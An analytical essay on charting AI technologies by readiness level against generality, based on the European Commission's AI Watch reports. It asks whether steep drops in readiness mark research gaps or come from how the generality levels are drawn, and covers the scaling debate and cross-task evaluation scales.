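# Step-like and Gradual AI Progress: Generality Levels and Deployment Timelines

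## How readiness and generality are charted together

Robot vacuum cleaners are ordinary household products, but robots that can also pick up clothes, scrub the bath and do the rest of the housework are not. Many AI technologies follow this pattern, with a narrow version on sale while the broad version has hardly left the laboratory. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a technical report for the European Commission, charts this pattern. On a nine-point scale of maturity, it gives the robot vacuum cleaner a 9, the highest mark, and the general home cleaner a 1. The second edition (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) kept both marks.

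The shape of these charts comes partly from the technology and partly from the choice of what to put on each axis. That choice therefore affects what we can learn about a technology from such a drop, and whether the drop helps us predict how long the broad version will take.

A readiness-vs-generality chart plots a technology's maturity on the vertical axis and its generality, meaning how many tasks, situations and conditions it must handle, on the horizontal axis. Each chart covers one technology at one date.

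### The readiness scale

The vertical axis shows technology readiness levels (TRLs), which come from spaceflight. Stan Sadin, a researcher at NASA, conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, and the agency adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a NASA white paper, describes two uses for the scale: assessing how mature one technology is, and comparing maturity consistently across different types of technology. The European Commission later adapted the wording for Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, and many funders now ask applicants for a particular level.

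| TRL | Where the evidence comes from | What has happened by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Laboratory | Someone has formulated an application, which is still speculative |
| 3 | Laboratory | Experiments support separate parts of the idea (proof of concept) |
| 4 | Laboratory | The basic components work together in a controlled setting |
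| 5 | Realistic environment | The components work together with realistic supporting elements |
| 6 | Realistic environment | A representative prototype works |
| 7 | Real operation | A prototype works in the setting where people will use it |
| 8 | Real operation | The final system meets its requirements and regulators have certified it |
| 9 | Real operation | The final system is in actual use |

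A realistic environment here is one that simulates real conditions or comes close to them. The boundaries between the three groups matter more than the other steps because the kind of evidence changes there, whereas a team can move from TRL 3 to TRL 4 while still working in the lab.

The scale also has limits at both ends. It starts at applied research, so TRL 1 has to include ideas whose underlying science does not exist yet. In the 2022 edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues assessed expert systems, programs that reason from a store of specialist knowledge. They rated a version with broad common sense at TRL 1 but added that it more likely belonged to a stage before TRL 1. TRL 9 covers both a product that has just entered regular use and one that half the world owns. If general use exposes a safety problem, the maker may have to withdraw a TRL 9 system, and assessors may have to reconsider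 its level.

Some researchers doubt that a scale from aerospace suits AI. In *RAIL*, a paper on automating readiness ratings, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) point out that NASA designed the scale for deterministic hardware and software. AI systems depend on data, behave partly at random, and are sensitive to differences between their training data and the inputs they receive later. A system that passed in the laboratory may therefore get worse unpredictably once people use it. The paper's own nine-level scale has a stricter top level, so a system in use stays at level 8 if it is not monitored for such decay.

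### Levels of generality

A driverless train can be ready for an underground line but not for the general railway, so driverless trains have no single TRL. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make the same point about machine translation, which has no TRL until someone specifies what the system should translate. Vasquez and colleagues made this a rule for their classifier. If a project claims a broad ability but offers evidence only for a narrow one, the classifier gives it the score that the evidence supports for the broad claim, which is usually lower.

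Scoring every version of a technology separately, such as a window cleaner and a lawnmower, would fix the scope but would not show whether the technology had become more general. Progress would mean that more versions scored well, and engineers could achieve that across the whole list with special-purpose machines, without ever building a general one.

The 2020 paper instead arranges the versions in nested levels. Each level adds to everything in the level below it, so the higher levels still include the small tasks. The paper also presents nesting as a fair picture of how technology develops, since progress is very often cumulative.

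A technology can become broader by covering more situations or by coping with worse conditions within them, such as noise or poor information. In speech recognition, the situations alone vary by both vocabulary size and number of languages. A nested scale has to put all of this on a single line, so it can include at most one of two recognisers when neither covers everything the other does, such as one with a huge vocabulary in one language and another with fifty words in each of twenty languages.

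No standard scale of generality exists across technologies, so level 2 for one technology does not correspond to level 2 for another. Most of the levels come from each technology's history, but those for machine translation and self-driving cars come from scales already in use.

Nesting has a mathematical consequence for the shape of the curve. Write G₁, G₂ and G₃ for the sets of tasks, situations and conditions at successive levels, so that

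G₁ ⊂ G₂ ⊂ G₃.

Let R(G) be the highest TRL that any team has reached with a system that handles all of G. A system that handles all of G₂ also handles all of G₁, because G₁ lies inside G₂. Whatever readiness a team has shown on the larger set, it has shown on the smaller one too. Hence

R(G₁) ≥ R(G₂) ≥ R(G₃).

When the generality levels are strictly nested, the curve can stay level or fall from left to right, but it can never rise. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write only that the points will typically form a descending curve, and they present the higher readiness of narrow technologies as a finding, though strict nesting guarantees the direction of the slope. The informative parts are where the curve falls and how far. It can also stay level, as in their example of the pencil, which is both general and ready as a writing device.

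A higher level does not always include the abilities of the levels below it. The middle level for home robots consists of single-task machines that handle varied objects, such as laundry folders, but a laundry folder cannot vacuum a floor. On a strictly nested scale, one machine would have to do both.

### Placing a point

For each generality level, the authors looked for the highest TRL that any research team or company had reached. They used a rubric they adapted from the US Air Force Research Laboratory's calculators for rating projects. The rubric lists typical evidence for each TRL. At TRL 3, for example, researchers have run experiments on small representative data sets, and at TRL 4 they have tackled full-scale problems.

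Martínez-Plumed and colleagues chart the best team rather than the average one because, they argue, competitors copy digital technology quickly. Researchers publish openly, share code, and take what they know with them when they change employers. This argument seems reasonable for speech recognition software but is weaker for robots, which a competitor also has to build and service.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that all their charts plot the maximum, so a 9 means that somebody has a working product somewhere within the level. It does not mean that any system handles the whole level, although R(G) above requires this and a reader would naturally assume it from the idea of nesting. For example, one chart covers programs that learn a task by watching a person do it, and its second level requires a program to learn from very few examples by drawing on background knowledge of one domain.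 The paper gives that level a 9 on the strength of spreadsheet automation, while noting that other domains had not got so far.

The authors saw a related difficulty with test scores. Suppose a face recognition system gets 70% on a benchmark that represents some level of generality. If most of its errors fall on noisy pictures, it is unclear whether the system has reached that level at a mid-range TRL or belongs one level down, where all the pictures are clean. They suggested that a score should be much higher, perhaps 99%, before it counts as evidence for a TRL. They left the systematic use of benchmarks for later work.

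Where the authors were unsure, or where outside experts disagreed with them, they drew a vertical bar instead of a single value. Some bars are long, such as the one for general-purpose transport scheduling, which runs from TRL 3 (the laboratory) to TRL 7 (real operation). The uncertainty has several causes, including thin information and vague definitions, and the authors admit that they are not specialists in every branch of AI. A statistical confidence interval would need ratings from many more people, which the authors hoped other groups would supply by repeating the exercise.

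Both axes are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. TRL 9 is above TRL 6, and TRL 6 is above TRL 3, but those two gaps are not necessarily equal. The horizontal spacing is also arbitrary. In a footnote, the authors concede that a grid would be more accurate than a plot and that the lines between their points have no real meaning, but they then interpret how steep the lines are.

Strictly, steepness has no meaning on such axes, because the spacing between levels is arbitrary. The order of the points does not depend on that spacing, so a reader can still tell which generality levels have reached real operation, which have not left the laboratory, and whether two neighbouring levels lie on opposite sides of that divide. A fall in readiness from 9 to 3 is large in this sense because it separates a product from a proof of concept, however far apart the two points are drawn.

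### Who made the ratings, and what they left out

Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Emilia Gómez of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, wrote the 2020 report with José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València. They wrote it for AI Watch, which the Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor AI in Europe. The report covers twelve technologies: eleven from seven branches of AI, and virtual assistants, which combine several branches. The same three published a journal version in 2021, titled *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*.

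The second edition has nine authors and covers four more technologies: audio-visual content generation, natural language generation, logistics robots, and robots for inspection and maintenance. Some of its content is older than its publication date. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues still define the best team as the best one in 2020, and the home robot ratings did not change, although the pages on driving include events from 2021. An unchanged rating may only mean that nobody revisited it, so comparing the two editions may not be a reliable way to measure two years of progress.

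The ratings are judgements. For the first edition, the authors chose the technologies from their own experience and defined the levels from the research and industry literature. They made a first assessment, and a panel of sixteen specialists then applied the rubric and sent comments. The authors combined their assessment with the panel's responses and showed the remaining disagreements as bars.

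They describe the panel as independent. Ten of its sixteen members came from Hernández-Orallo's university, four from the Commission and two from elsewhere. One of the ten, Carlos Monserrat, is listed in the second edition as both a panel member and an author. These ties matter more for ratings in the middle of the scale, where colleagues who share a view of the field may also share its mistakes, than for clear cases such as robot vacuum cleaners, which few people would dispute are in use. They don't make any particular rating wrong. The authors themselves wanted a larger group with more training on TRLs, and a formal procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the others' answers.

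Readiness here includes techniques, knowledge, data and computing power. It excludes the financial cost of deployment, economic benefits, labour markets, regulatory delays and social acceptance.

This boundary is hard to maintain because the TRL scale already includes some of the factors the authors meant to exclude. TRL 8 requires certification by regulators, so a system cannot get past TRL 7 if the law has no procedure for approving it, however well it works. The 2022 edition attributes the absence of highly automated cars from the market to a lack of legal frameworks for them. Cost affects the score less directly, because TRL 9 requires actual use and high costs limit use. A low score on one of these charts is therefore weaker evidence of technical difficulty than the list of exclusions suggests.

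### Steps across levels and jumps over time

People describe AI progress as "step-like" in two senses. The first is a step, which on these charts means a large fall in readiness between two adjacent generality levels at one date. The second is a jump, a sudden improvement over time that is well above the earlier trend. A single chart can show a step, but identifying a jump requires a series of measurements.

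A chart of readiness against generality can show a large step between two levels even if readiness never jumped over time. For example, suppose readiness at each of two generality levels rises by one TRL every two years. Work on the narrow level starts at TRL 1 in 2000 and reaches TRL 9 in 2016. Work on the broad level starts at TRL 1 in 2012 and reaches TRL 3 by 2016. A chart for 2016 would therefore show a drop from TRL 9 to TRL 3. At the same rate, the broad level would reach TRL 9 in 2028.

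The chart can also be flat when progress is sudden. If every generality level of a technology were at TRL 4 one year and TRL 9 the next, the chart would be flat in both years, despite the enormous jump in readiness between them.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa over time by plotting their curves for 2000, 2010 and 2020 on one chart. In 2000, the steep fall in readiness came after the first level, where an assistant answers set written queries in one domain. By 2020, the step had moved right and came after the second level, which covers spoken questions on many subjects. Three curves ten years apart cannot show whether readiness at the second level rose gradually or in a jump, since either would produce the same curves.

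A step has three main interpretations. It may mark a research gap, a barrier that takes a new idea or method to cross. It may be a level artefact, which disappears when someone divides the generality scale differently. Or the broad version may already work to some extent, but reliability, cost and rules keep it out of use.

The three readings need not compete, since the 2020 report contains material for all of them. It says that a steep curve may point to a need for fundamental research, but also that a curve's shape depends on how the report defines the levels, and that splitting a level may flatten it. The report mentions safety, usability and public expectations when explaining a different shape, a flat curve stuck at middling TRLs, but the same obstacles can hold back one level while the level below it goes on sale. The report says the right interpretation will probably vary from case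 to case. Even a single technology can fit more than one. A household robot might need a new method for gripping soft objects and then, once that is solved, cost more than most households would pay.

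## The view that a steep step marks missing research

Engineers with a product at the narrow level also have customers, income and working parts. If reaching the broad level took only more of the same work, they should have got at least partway there. When the narrow version is at TRL 9 and the broad one is still at TRL 1, as with expert systems and common sense, it is natural to suspect they lack an idea.

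Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that going from 70% to 80% on a benchmark is usually a matter of time and needs no radical innovation. Going from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often needs something deeper than incremental work, because it may require discoveries that nobody has made yet. They therefore thought technologies with flatter curves looked more promising. In 2020 these were recommender systems, face recognition, transport scheduling and self-driving cars. The technologies with steep curves were expert systems, text recognition, home cleaning robots, negotiation agents and programs that learn a task by watching it.

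Part of this argument is true by definition. At TRL 1, researchers have only observed the basic principles, so any technology at that level still needs research. But we cannot tell from the rating whether that research will require a new idea or just years of development with known methods, and the step would be a research gap only if a new idea were needed.

A research gap can also close quickly once someone has the idea. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of BERT, a 2018 language model that went from a new technique to a working part of Google's search engine in less than a year. On this view, readiness at the broad level could stay low for decades and then jump.

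### Why the gap might persist

Research funding may help keep these gaps open. When a funder asks for a particular TRL, a team can reach it most easily by narrowing the task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues add that some funding calls encourage applicants to demonstrate their technology in a single domain. Applicants pick a domain where their techniques work well and adjust the system by hand until it works. Those adjustments may be useless in any other domain. If enough projects do this, they produce a collection of finished narrow systems and very little progress on the broad one.

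The authors worry most about programmes for early-stage research, such as the Commission's Future and Emerging Technologies. They accept that some solutions built for one domain later generalise, and want applicants to be explicit about this. They don't count how many projects narrowed their aims to reach a TRL, so we don't know how large the effect is. Companies have a reason to aim for broader uses instead, since the authors point out that a technology with many uses brings a better return on investment.

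The press and other scientists also give more attention to narrow results. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at the board game Go, got more publicity than its successors, even though they generalised the technique to other board games and didn't use human knowledge of how to play.

Success with one method can also draw researchers away from the alternatives. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) describes AI as a field repeatedly "bullied by success". When probabilistic methods began to solve problems that had defeated symbolic logic, logic almost disappeared from AI courses. When researchers later wanted to combine the two, few people still had the skills. By 2017, a young vision researcher had told Darwiche that top conferences would not accept a vision paper without deep learning in it.

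Funding targets, publicity and the appeal of a successful method could all explain why few people work on the broad problem, but they don't show that the problem needs a new idea. If teams avoided it only because nobody would pay them, existing methods might be enough to solve it once the work was funded.

### Why generality might need new methods

Darwiche offers a more direct reason to expect a barrier. One way to build an AI system is to fit a function to data, as a neural network does, so that it maps inputs straight to outputs. Another is to give it a model of how something works and have it reason from that. Darwiche borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl of a driver who navigates either by a list of turns or by a map. The list stops working when a road is closed, but a driver with a map can find another route.

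A longer list doesn't solve this, because no list of manageable size can cover every combination of open and closed roads. With 20 roads there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and each further road doubles the number. On this argument, a narrow system can get by with the list, but a general one needs the map, which can't be produced by adding more turns to the list.

The argument works against systems that store an answer for every situation. It is weaker against a neural network that learns something like a map from its training data, because the method that produced the narrow system might then also produce the general one. Darwiche did not rule out learning very complex functions from data alone.

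Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and left Meta after twelve years to found AMI Labs, makes a related case about today's large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word in a text. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers LLMs useful but thinks they won't lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. AMI Labs, which has reportedly raised $1 billion, is instead building "world models", systems that predict how their actions will affect their surroundings. According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), the company uses a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores details that nobody could predict.

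In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed to robots and self-driving cars, which also appear on the Commission's charts. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that no robot can do a task without being trained for it and that no company has a level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Yet any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. He concluded that AI understands language far better than it understands the physical world.

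The comparison with the teenager is good evidence that current systems learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence about products, because a company that can afford millions of hours of driving data does not need a car that learns to drive in ten hours. The lack of a level 5 car is also consistent with the other two readings of a step. LeCun doesn't expect a sudden leap. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report of the same visit, he says that robots will need a completely new kind of AI system, but that AI advances gradually across many fields.

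### The AAAI survey

Many researchers shared the doubt about scaling, which means making existing kinds of system larger and training them on more data with more computing power. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Most (67%) worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

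The best-known result concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve it. The article presents this as a judgment of LLMs, but the survey question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which is broader.

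The sample leans heavily towards universities, with a smaller share from the companies that train the largest models. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so a percentage for one topic may not represent all 475 respondents.

The people who think something is missing disagree about what it is. Of respondents to a question about human-level reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques it requires would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. LeCun expects the answer to come from deep learning, though not from LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that a system has to act in the world and cannot learn how by watching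 video. The chapter also suggests that researchers may already have some, or even most, of the building blocks for a robot with human-level abilities.

AI has advanced greatly since the survey, especially in mathematics and programming. In October 2026, even LeCun exempted those two fields from the complaint that current AI only repeats what people already know. This progress counts against the respondents who expected human-level reasoning to be mostly symbolic, although some of the systems use symbolic tools such as calculators. It doesn't settle the question about AGI, since LeCun's explanation is that code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences and the physical world does not.

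It is also unclear whether this progress counts as scaling. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a blog post on whether AGI needs further ideas, lists reasoning models as a major advance since GPT-4. These models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Someone who doubted in early 2025 that size alone would be enough could cite them as the missing idea, but a believer in scaling could reply that they are still large neural networks trained on a lot of data.

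### The reply from scale

Researchers have crossed some gaps without the kind of idea they had expected to need. Darwiche, though sceptical of neural networks, gives a good account of how this happened in speech and vision. Neural networks were already decades old, but researchers had gained far more data, faster computers and better statistical techniques for fitting functions. They also found that some tasks that had seemed to require reasoning did not. In 2017 Darwiche asked whether deep learning could pass a science test at the level of a competent middle-school pupil, and language models now pass much harder exams.

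Darwiche warns, however, that researchers had also relaxed their standards. Early researchers measured a translation system by how far it fell short of 100% accuracy, while users of web translation are happy with anything that gives them the gist. Some gaps that seemed to close may therefore have closed partly because the task became easier.

A more recent reply accepts that an idea may be missing but denies that this puts AGI far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from 2026, uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted *a* years can be expected to last about *a* years more. Its figures fit a simple formula in which the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next comparable advance is

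P(T > t) = a / (a + t).

If the last advance of a given importance is a years old, there is an even chance that the next one comes within a years and a one-in-four chance that it comes within a/3 years. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, was nine years old in 2026, which gives an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and a little over five.

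These figures depend on how big the missing idea is. The post's list of landmarks also includes chain-of-thought reasoning, from 2024. If the missing idea is only that big, the same formula gives an even chance of finding it within two years. The post also assumes that the growing number of researchers makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Its other argument is that a new method has usually been needed only once the old one stopped improving with scale, and that LLMs are still improving. In 2025, TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported researchers' view that investments in scaling were bringing diminishing returns. Progress since then supports the blog post's argument, at least for tasks that a model can do on a computer, but is weaker evidence about robots.

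AI companies do not rely on scale alone. In *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimates that scaling makes up about half of the company's effort. Differences in knowledge also only partly explain the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasts for the research organisation RAND and found that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

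### Three signs of a research gap

Evidence about a particular technology can be more useful than general views about scaling. If a step marks a research gap, three things should follow.

| Sign | What we would expect if an idea is missing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate products fail to appear | Companies try to build versions between the two levels, but these never get past the prototype | Each generation of products handles somewhat more than the last |
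| More data and money do not help | Results at the broad level stall while spending on the existing method keeps rising | Results keep improving with the same method |
| The crossing coincides with a new method | The first systems to work at the broad level use a method that earlier ones lacked | The old method succeeds once it has enough data and computing power |

Intermediate products can be missing simply because nobody would buy them, so their absence is informative only where companies have made a serious attempt.

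To apply the second sign, we have to hold the task and the standard of success fixed. Otherwise we could mistake a change like the one in machine translation for the effect of money and data. The results must also come from the broad level, since a company can spend heavily on perfecting the narrow product and learn little about the broad one.

The third sign can be seen only after someone has crossed the gap, and even then the cause can be hard to isolate. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues credit the rise of voice assistants to better hardware, neural methods and larger collections of data, which all arrived in the same period. The best test would be to run the old method on the new data and hardware and see whether it still fails. People also need to agree on what counts as a new method. Darwiche regarded the new techniques for training neural networks as better ways of fitting functions to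 data, while some of his colleagues considered them breakthroughs.

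## The view that the step comes from how levels are drawn

A curve can also be steep because its levels are far apart. If someone rates a robot that vacuums and a robot that does all the housework, with nothing in between, readiness will fall sharply from the first to the second whether or not the second robot requires a missing idea. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept that splitting one level into two or three may make the curve flatter.

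They also see splitting levels as a way to make progress. A level that looks out of reach may break up into smaller steps that researchers can work on and companies can sell. Their example is the robot vacuum cleaner, a modest intermediate step that created an industry able to invest in the next step.

On this view, a steep step results from how the levels are drawn, and better levels would remove it. That is sometimes true, but the levels are nested, which limits how much redrawing them can help.

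### What splitting a level can and cannot do

Suppose G₁ and G₂ are neighbouring levels, and someone refines the scale by inserting a new level G′ between them, so that G₁ ⊂ G′ ⊂ G₂. Readiness cannot rise as nested levels get broader, so

R(G₁) ≥ R(G′) ≥ R(G₂).

The two new drops add up to the old one:

[R(G₁) − R(G′)] + [R(G′) − R(G₂)] = R(G₁) − R(G₂).

Refinement therefore spreads a fixed total over more steps. If someone splits a drop into *k* parts, the largest part is at least 1/*k* of the original, so a drop of 6 needs at least three parts before none of them is larger than 2. (Subtraction is only rough on an ordinal scale, but the inequality holds without it.)

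In an invented example, a technology is rated 9, 3 and 1 at three levels, and someone inserts a new level between the two narrowest.

| What exists at the new level | Ratings | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that works in real operation | 9, 7, 3, 1 | 4 |
| Only a proof of concept | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 6 |
| A product in regular use | 9, 9, 3, 1 | 6 |

The relabelling is the same in all three rows, but the curve gets flatter only in the first. So flattening a step requires both a new label and evidence of a machine at the intermediate level that is readier than the broad version but less ready than the narrow one.

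Even when the drop stays at 6, the split narrows down where the difficulty lies. With 9, 3, 3, 1, it lies between the narrowest level and the new one. With 9, 9, 3, 1, it lies between the new level and the next. We could keep splitting whichever interval contains the drop. If the drop never breaks into smaller ones, we will eventually trace it to a single added requirement, such as gripping soft objects. That would be much better evidence of a research gap than the original chart, although the drop could also come from regulators or customers objecting to that requirement.

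A flatter curve doesn't mean the broad version is close: in the example, the last rating is 1 in every row. It also doesn't rule out a research gap, since engineers may manage each small step by adding special-purpose parts, and that approach may stop working before the broad level.

The vacuum cleaner also shows that an intermediate product can bring money into a field without much of it going towards generality. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues hoped that an industry at the narrow level would pay for work on the broader ones, but they observed that makers of home robots were competing by adding video calls and voice assistants, not the ability to handle objects.

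### Why the levels are often far apart

Most levels come from each technology's history and from what people had come to expect of it, so the lower levels tend to describe existing products and the top level what people hope for. The top level for expert systems, for example, combines broad knowledge, common sense, creative responses and reasoning about what the system does not know. A level that combines several abilities can be rated no higher than the hardest of them.

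The top level for speech recognition also combines capabilities with different timelines. The authors expected larger datasets and models to deal with noise and accents in the short or medium term, but they considered working out what a speaker intends a long-term goal. Splitting the level would probably produce two quite different ratings.

The step in machine translation comes largely from how its levels are drawn. The third level is low-quality, fully automatic translation, which the authors rated at TRL 9. The next level is high-quality, fully automatic translation in a restricted domain, which they rated at TRL 1 to 3. Readiness drops when the scale starts to require high quality, even though the range of texts gets narrower. The authors knew that this older classification mixes autonomy and quality with generality, but kept it because its top two levels do differ in generality. However,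 the drop comes just before those two levels, so it is poor evidence that breadth is the obstacle.

Face recognition is the best test of refinement in practice, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues redrew its levels for the 2022 edition.

| Edition | Levels, from narrow to broad | TRLs | Largest drop between midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ideal photographs; partly controlled conditions; uncontrolled conditions | 9; 7–9; 1–3 | 6 |
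| 2022 | Checking one face against one photograph; searching a database in controlled conditions; crowds and poor light; equal accuracy across demographic groups; faces in medical masks | 9; 9; 5–9; 3–5; 1–4 | 3 |

The largest drop halved, partly because the 2022 levels separated two requirements that the top level in 2020 had combined. To reach that level, a system had to cope with poor light and awkward angles, and also work equally well for people of different races and sexes. The authors had evidence in 2022 that systems could handle the difficult pictures. They cited surveillance systems in use in China, India and Uruguay, and a test by the US standards institute NIST on photographs of more than eight million people.

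However, some of the flattening was only relabelling. In 2020 the authors counted the cameras in the Shanghai Metro as evidence for partly controlled conditions, and in 2022 they used the same system to support the rating for crowds and poor light. They also added the level for masks, which nobody had thought to include before the pandemic. The new chart therefore does more than refine the old one, and we can't tell how much of the change reflects new evidence.

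### Two dimensions on one line

When we refine the levels, we assume that we know which level comes next. If a technology can become more general in two ways, we have to choose which one to add first, and that choice can turn a flat curve into a steep one.

Another invented example is a delivery robot that has to work in more places and more kinds of weather. The table gives its TRL for each combination.

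| | Dry weather only | All weather |
|---|---|---|
| A few streets | 9 | 6 |
| The whole country | 3 | 3 |

If we add weather first and places second, the ratings fall evenly, from 9 to 6 to 3. If we add places first, they drop sharply from 9 to 3 and then stay at 3. In both orders, each level includes the one before it, and the ratings describe the same robot on the same day. Someone who saw only the first chart might expect steady progress, while someone who saw only the second might look for a research gap.

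The number of possible charts grows quickly. With five grades of place and five of weather, there are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways to get from the narrowest combination to the broadest one grade at a time. Publishing the whole grid would avoid the choice, but the authors would then need 25 ratings where a single path needs nine.

The 2022 face recognition chart reflects such a choice, since it puts equal accuracy across demographic groups before masks but could have put masks first. The evidence for masks came from a NIST test in which about 200 algorithms matched one face to one photograph, using border-crossing pictures with masks added artificially. The algorithms still failed on 10% to 40% of the masked images. This test added only masks to the task at the narrowest level. On a strictly nested scale, the top level would need a test that combined masks with crowds, poor light and a varied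 population.

A product can also be at different levels in different conditions. The 2022 edition makes this point about driving systems, whose automation level may be lower at night or in rain.

### Do the "steep" charts have bigger steps?

To judge from a chart's steepness how much research is missing, we would at least need a consistent way to measure steepness. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) gave no rule for calling some charts flatter and others steep. The table below compares their descriptions with the largest drop between neighbouring levels. Where they gave a range, one column uses the midpoint and the other uses the top, which is arguably closer to their aim of charting the best team.

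| Technology | Their description | TRLs, from narrow to broad | Largest drop (midpoints) | Largest drop (tops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Flatter | 9; 9; 2–6; 2–4 | 5 | 3 |
| Face recognition | Flatter | 9; 7–9; 1–3 | 6 | 6 |
| Transport scheduling | Flatter | 9; 9; 3–7 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-driving cars | Flatter | 9; 9; 9; 5–7; 5–7; 1–3 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert systems | Steep | 9; 5–9; 1 | 6 | 8 |
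| Learning a task by watching | Steep | 9; 9; 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Text recognition | Steep | 9; 9; 5–9; 2–6 | 3 | 3 |
| Home cleaning robots | Steep | 9; 3; 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiation agents | Steep | 9; 3–5; 1–3 | 5 | 4 |

These figures are rough. The paper's captions and main text give slightly different ratings for text recognition and for one level of driving automation, but the largest midpoint drops are about 3 and 4 with either set.

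The authors called face recognition flatter, with a drop of 6, but called text recognition steep, though its drop of about 3 is the smallest midpoint figure in the table. Machine translation, which they put in neither group, has a midpoint drop of 7.

The size of a chart's largest drop matches its number of levels better than its description as flatter or steep. Using midpoints, the largest drop averages 4.8 in the flatter charts and 5.4 in the steep ones, compared with 5.7 in the six charts with three levels and 4 in the three charts with four or more. We would expect this pattern if coarse levels were producing some of the steepness. However, nine charts are too few to prove it, and a technology that has developed gradually may also have more milestones to turn into levels.

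Still, the authors' sorting of the charts isn't arbitrary, because it mostly agrees with a test that uses only the order of the TRLs. A chart passes if readiness falls directly from real operation (TRL 7 to 9) to the laboratory (TRL 1 to 4) between two neighbouring levels of generality. When the midpoint of each TRL range is used, all five charts that the authors called steep pass, but so do two of the four they called flatter (recommender systems and face recognition), so the test agrees with them on seven of the nine. Text recognition only just passes, since its last two ranges, 5–9 and 2–6, overlap.

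### When one score covers two levels

Test scores do not remove the need for this judgement, because a score can hide a boundary between levels. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores 70% and fails mostly on noisy pictures.

Suppose that 70% of the pictures are clean and 30% are noisy. One system gets every clean picture right and every noisy one wrong. Another gets 70% of each kind right. Both score 70% overall, so the average doesn't distinguish them. But the first could be a good product for clean pictures, while the second is unreliable on both kinds.

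Requiring a score of 99%, as the authors suggested, works only if the benchmark contains enough of the difficult cases. If the overall score is *s* and difficult pictures make up a share *p* of the test, the score on the difficult pictures alone must be at least

1 − (1 − *s*) / *p*.

If 30% of the pictures are noisy, a system that scores 99% overall must get at least 96.7% of the noisy ones right. If only 1% are noisy, it could get the same score and fail on every one of them. The paper also raises the concern that developers might tune a system to the benchmark, with the result that it never gets from TRL 7 to TRL 9.

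Reporting results separately for easy and difficult cases is safer, but it again requires deciding what counts as difficult, preferably without inventing a new scale for each technology.

### Scales that apply across tasks

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) uses a grid with only two columns for generality, narrow and general. The rows rate how well a system performs compared with people, so a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Without intermediate levels of generality, nobody has to choose their order, but the grid also can't show where a technology gets stuck between narrow and general. Because the rows measure performance rather than readiness, a system rated superhuman might never have been used outside a laboratory.

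*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes a much finer approach. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who had worked on the readiness charts, co-wrote it. The paper rates individual test questions on 18 scales by what each question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete.

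Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A rule of thumb based on how many people could answer was used to make the scales comparable. At level *l*, a random sample of 10ˡ people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. That means about three people in every 10ˡ can answer, or roughly three in a thousand at level 3.

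They had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted how often each model succeeded as the demand rose. When plotting one scale, they left out questions that were more demanding on any other scale, to make it less likely that a failure had another cause. They defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

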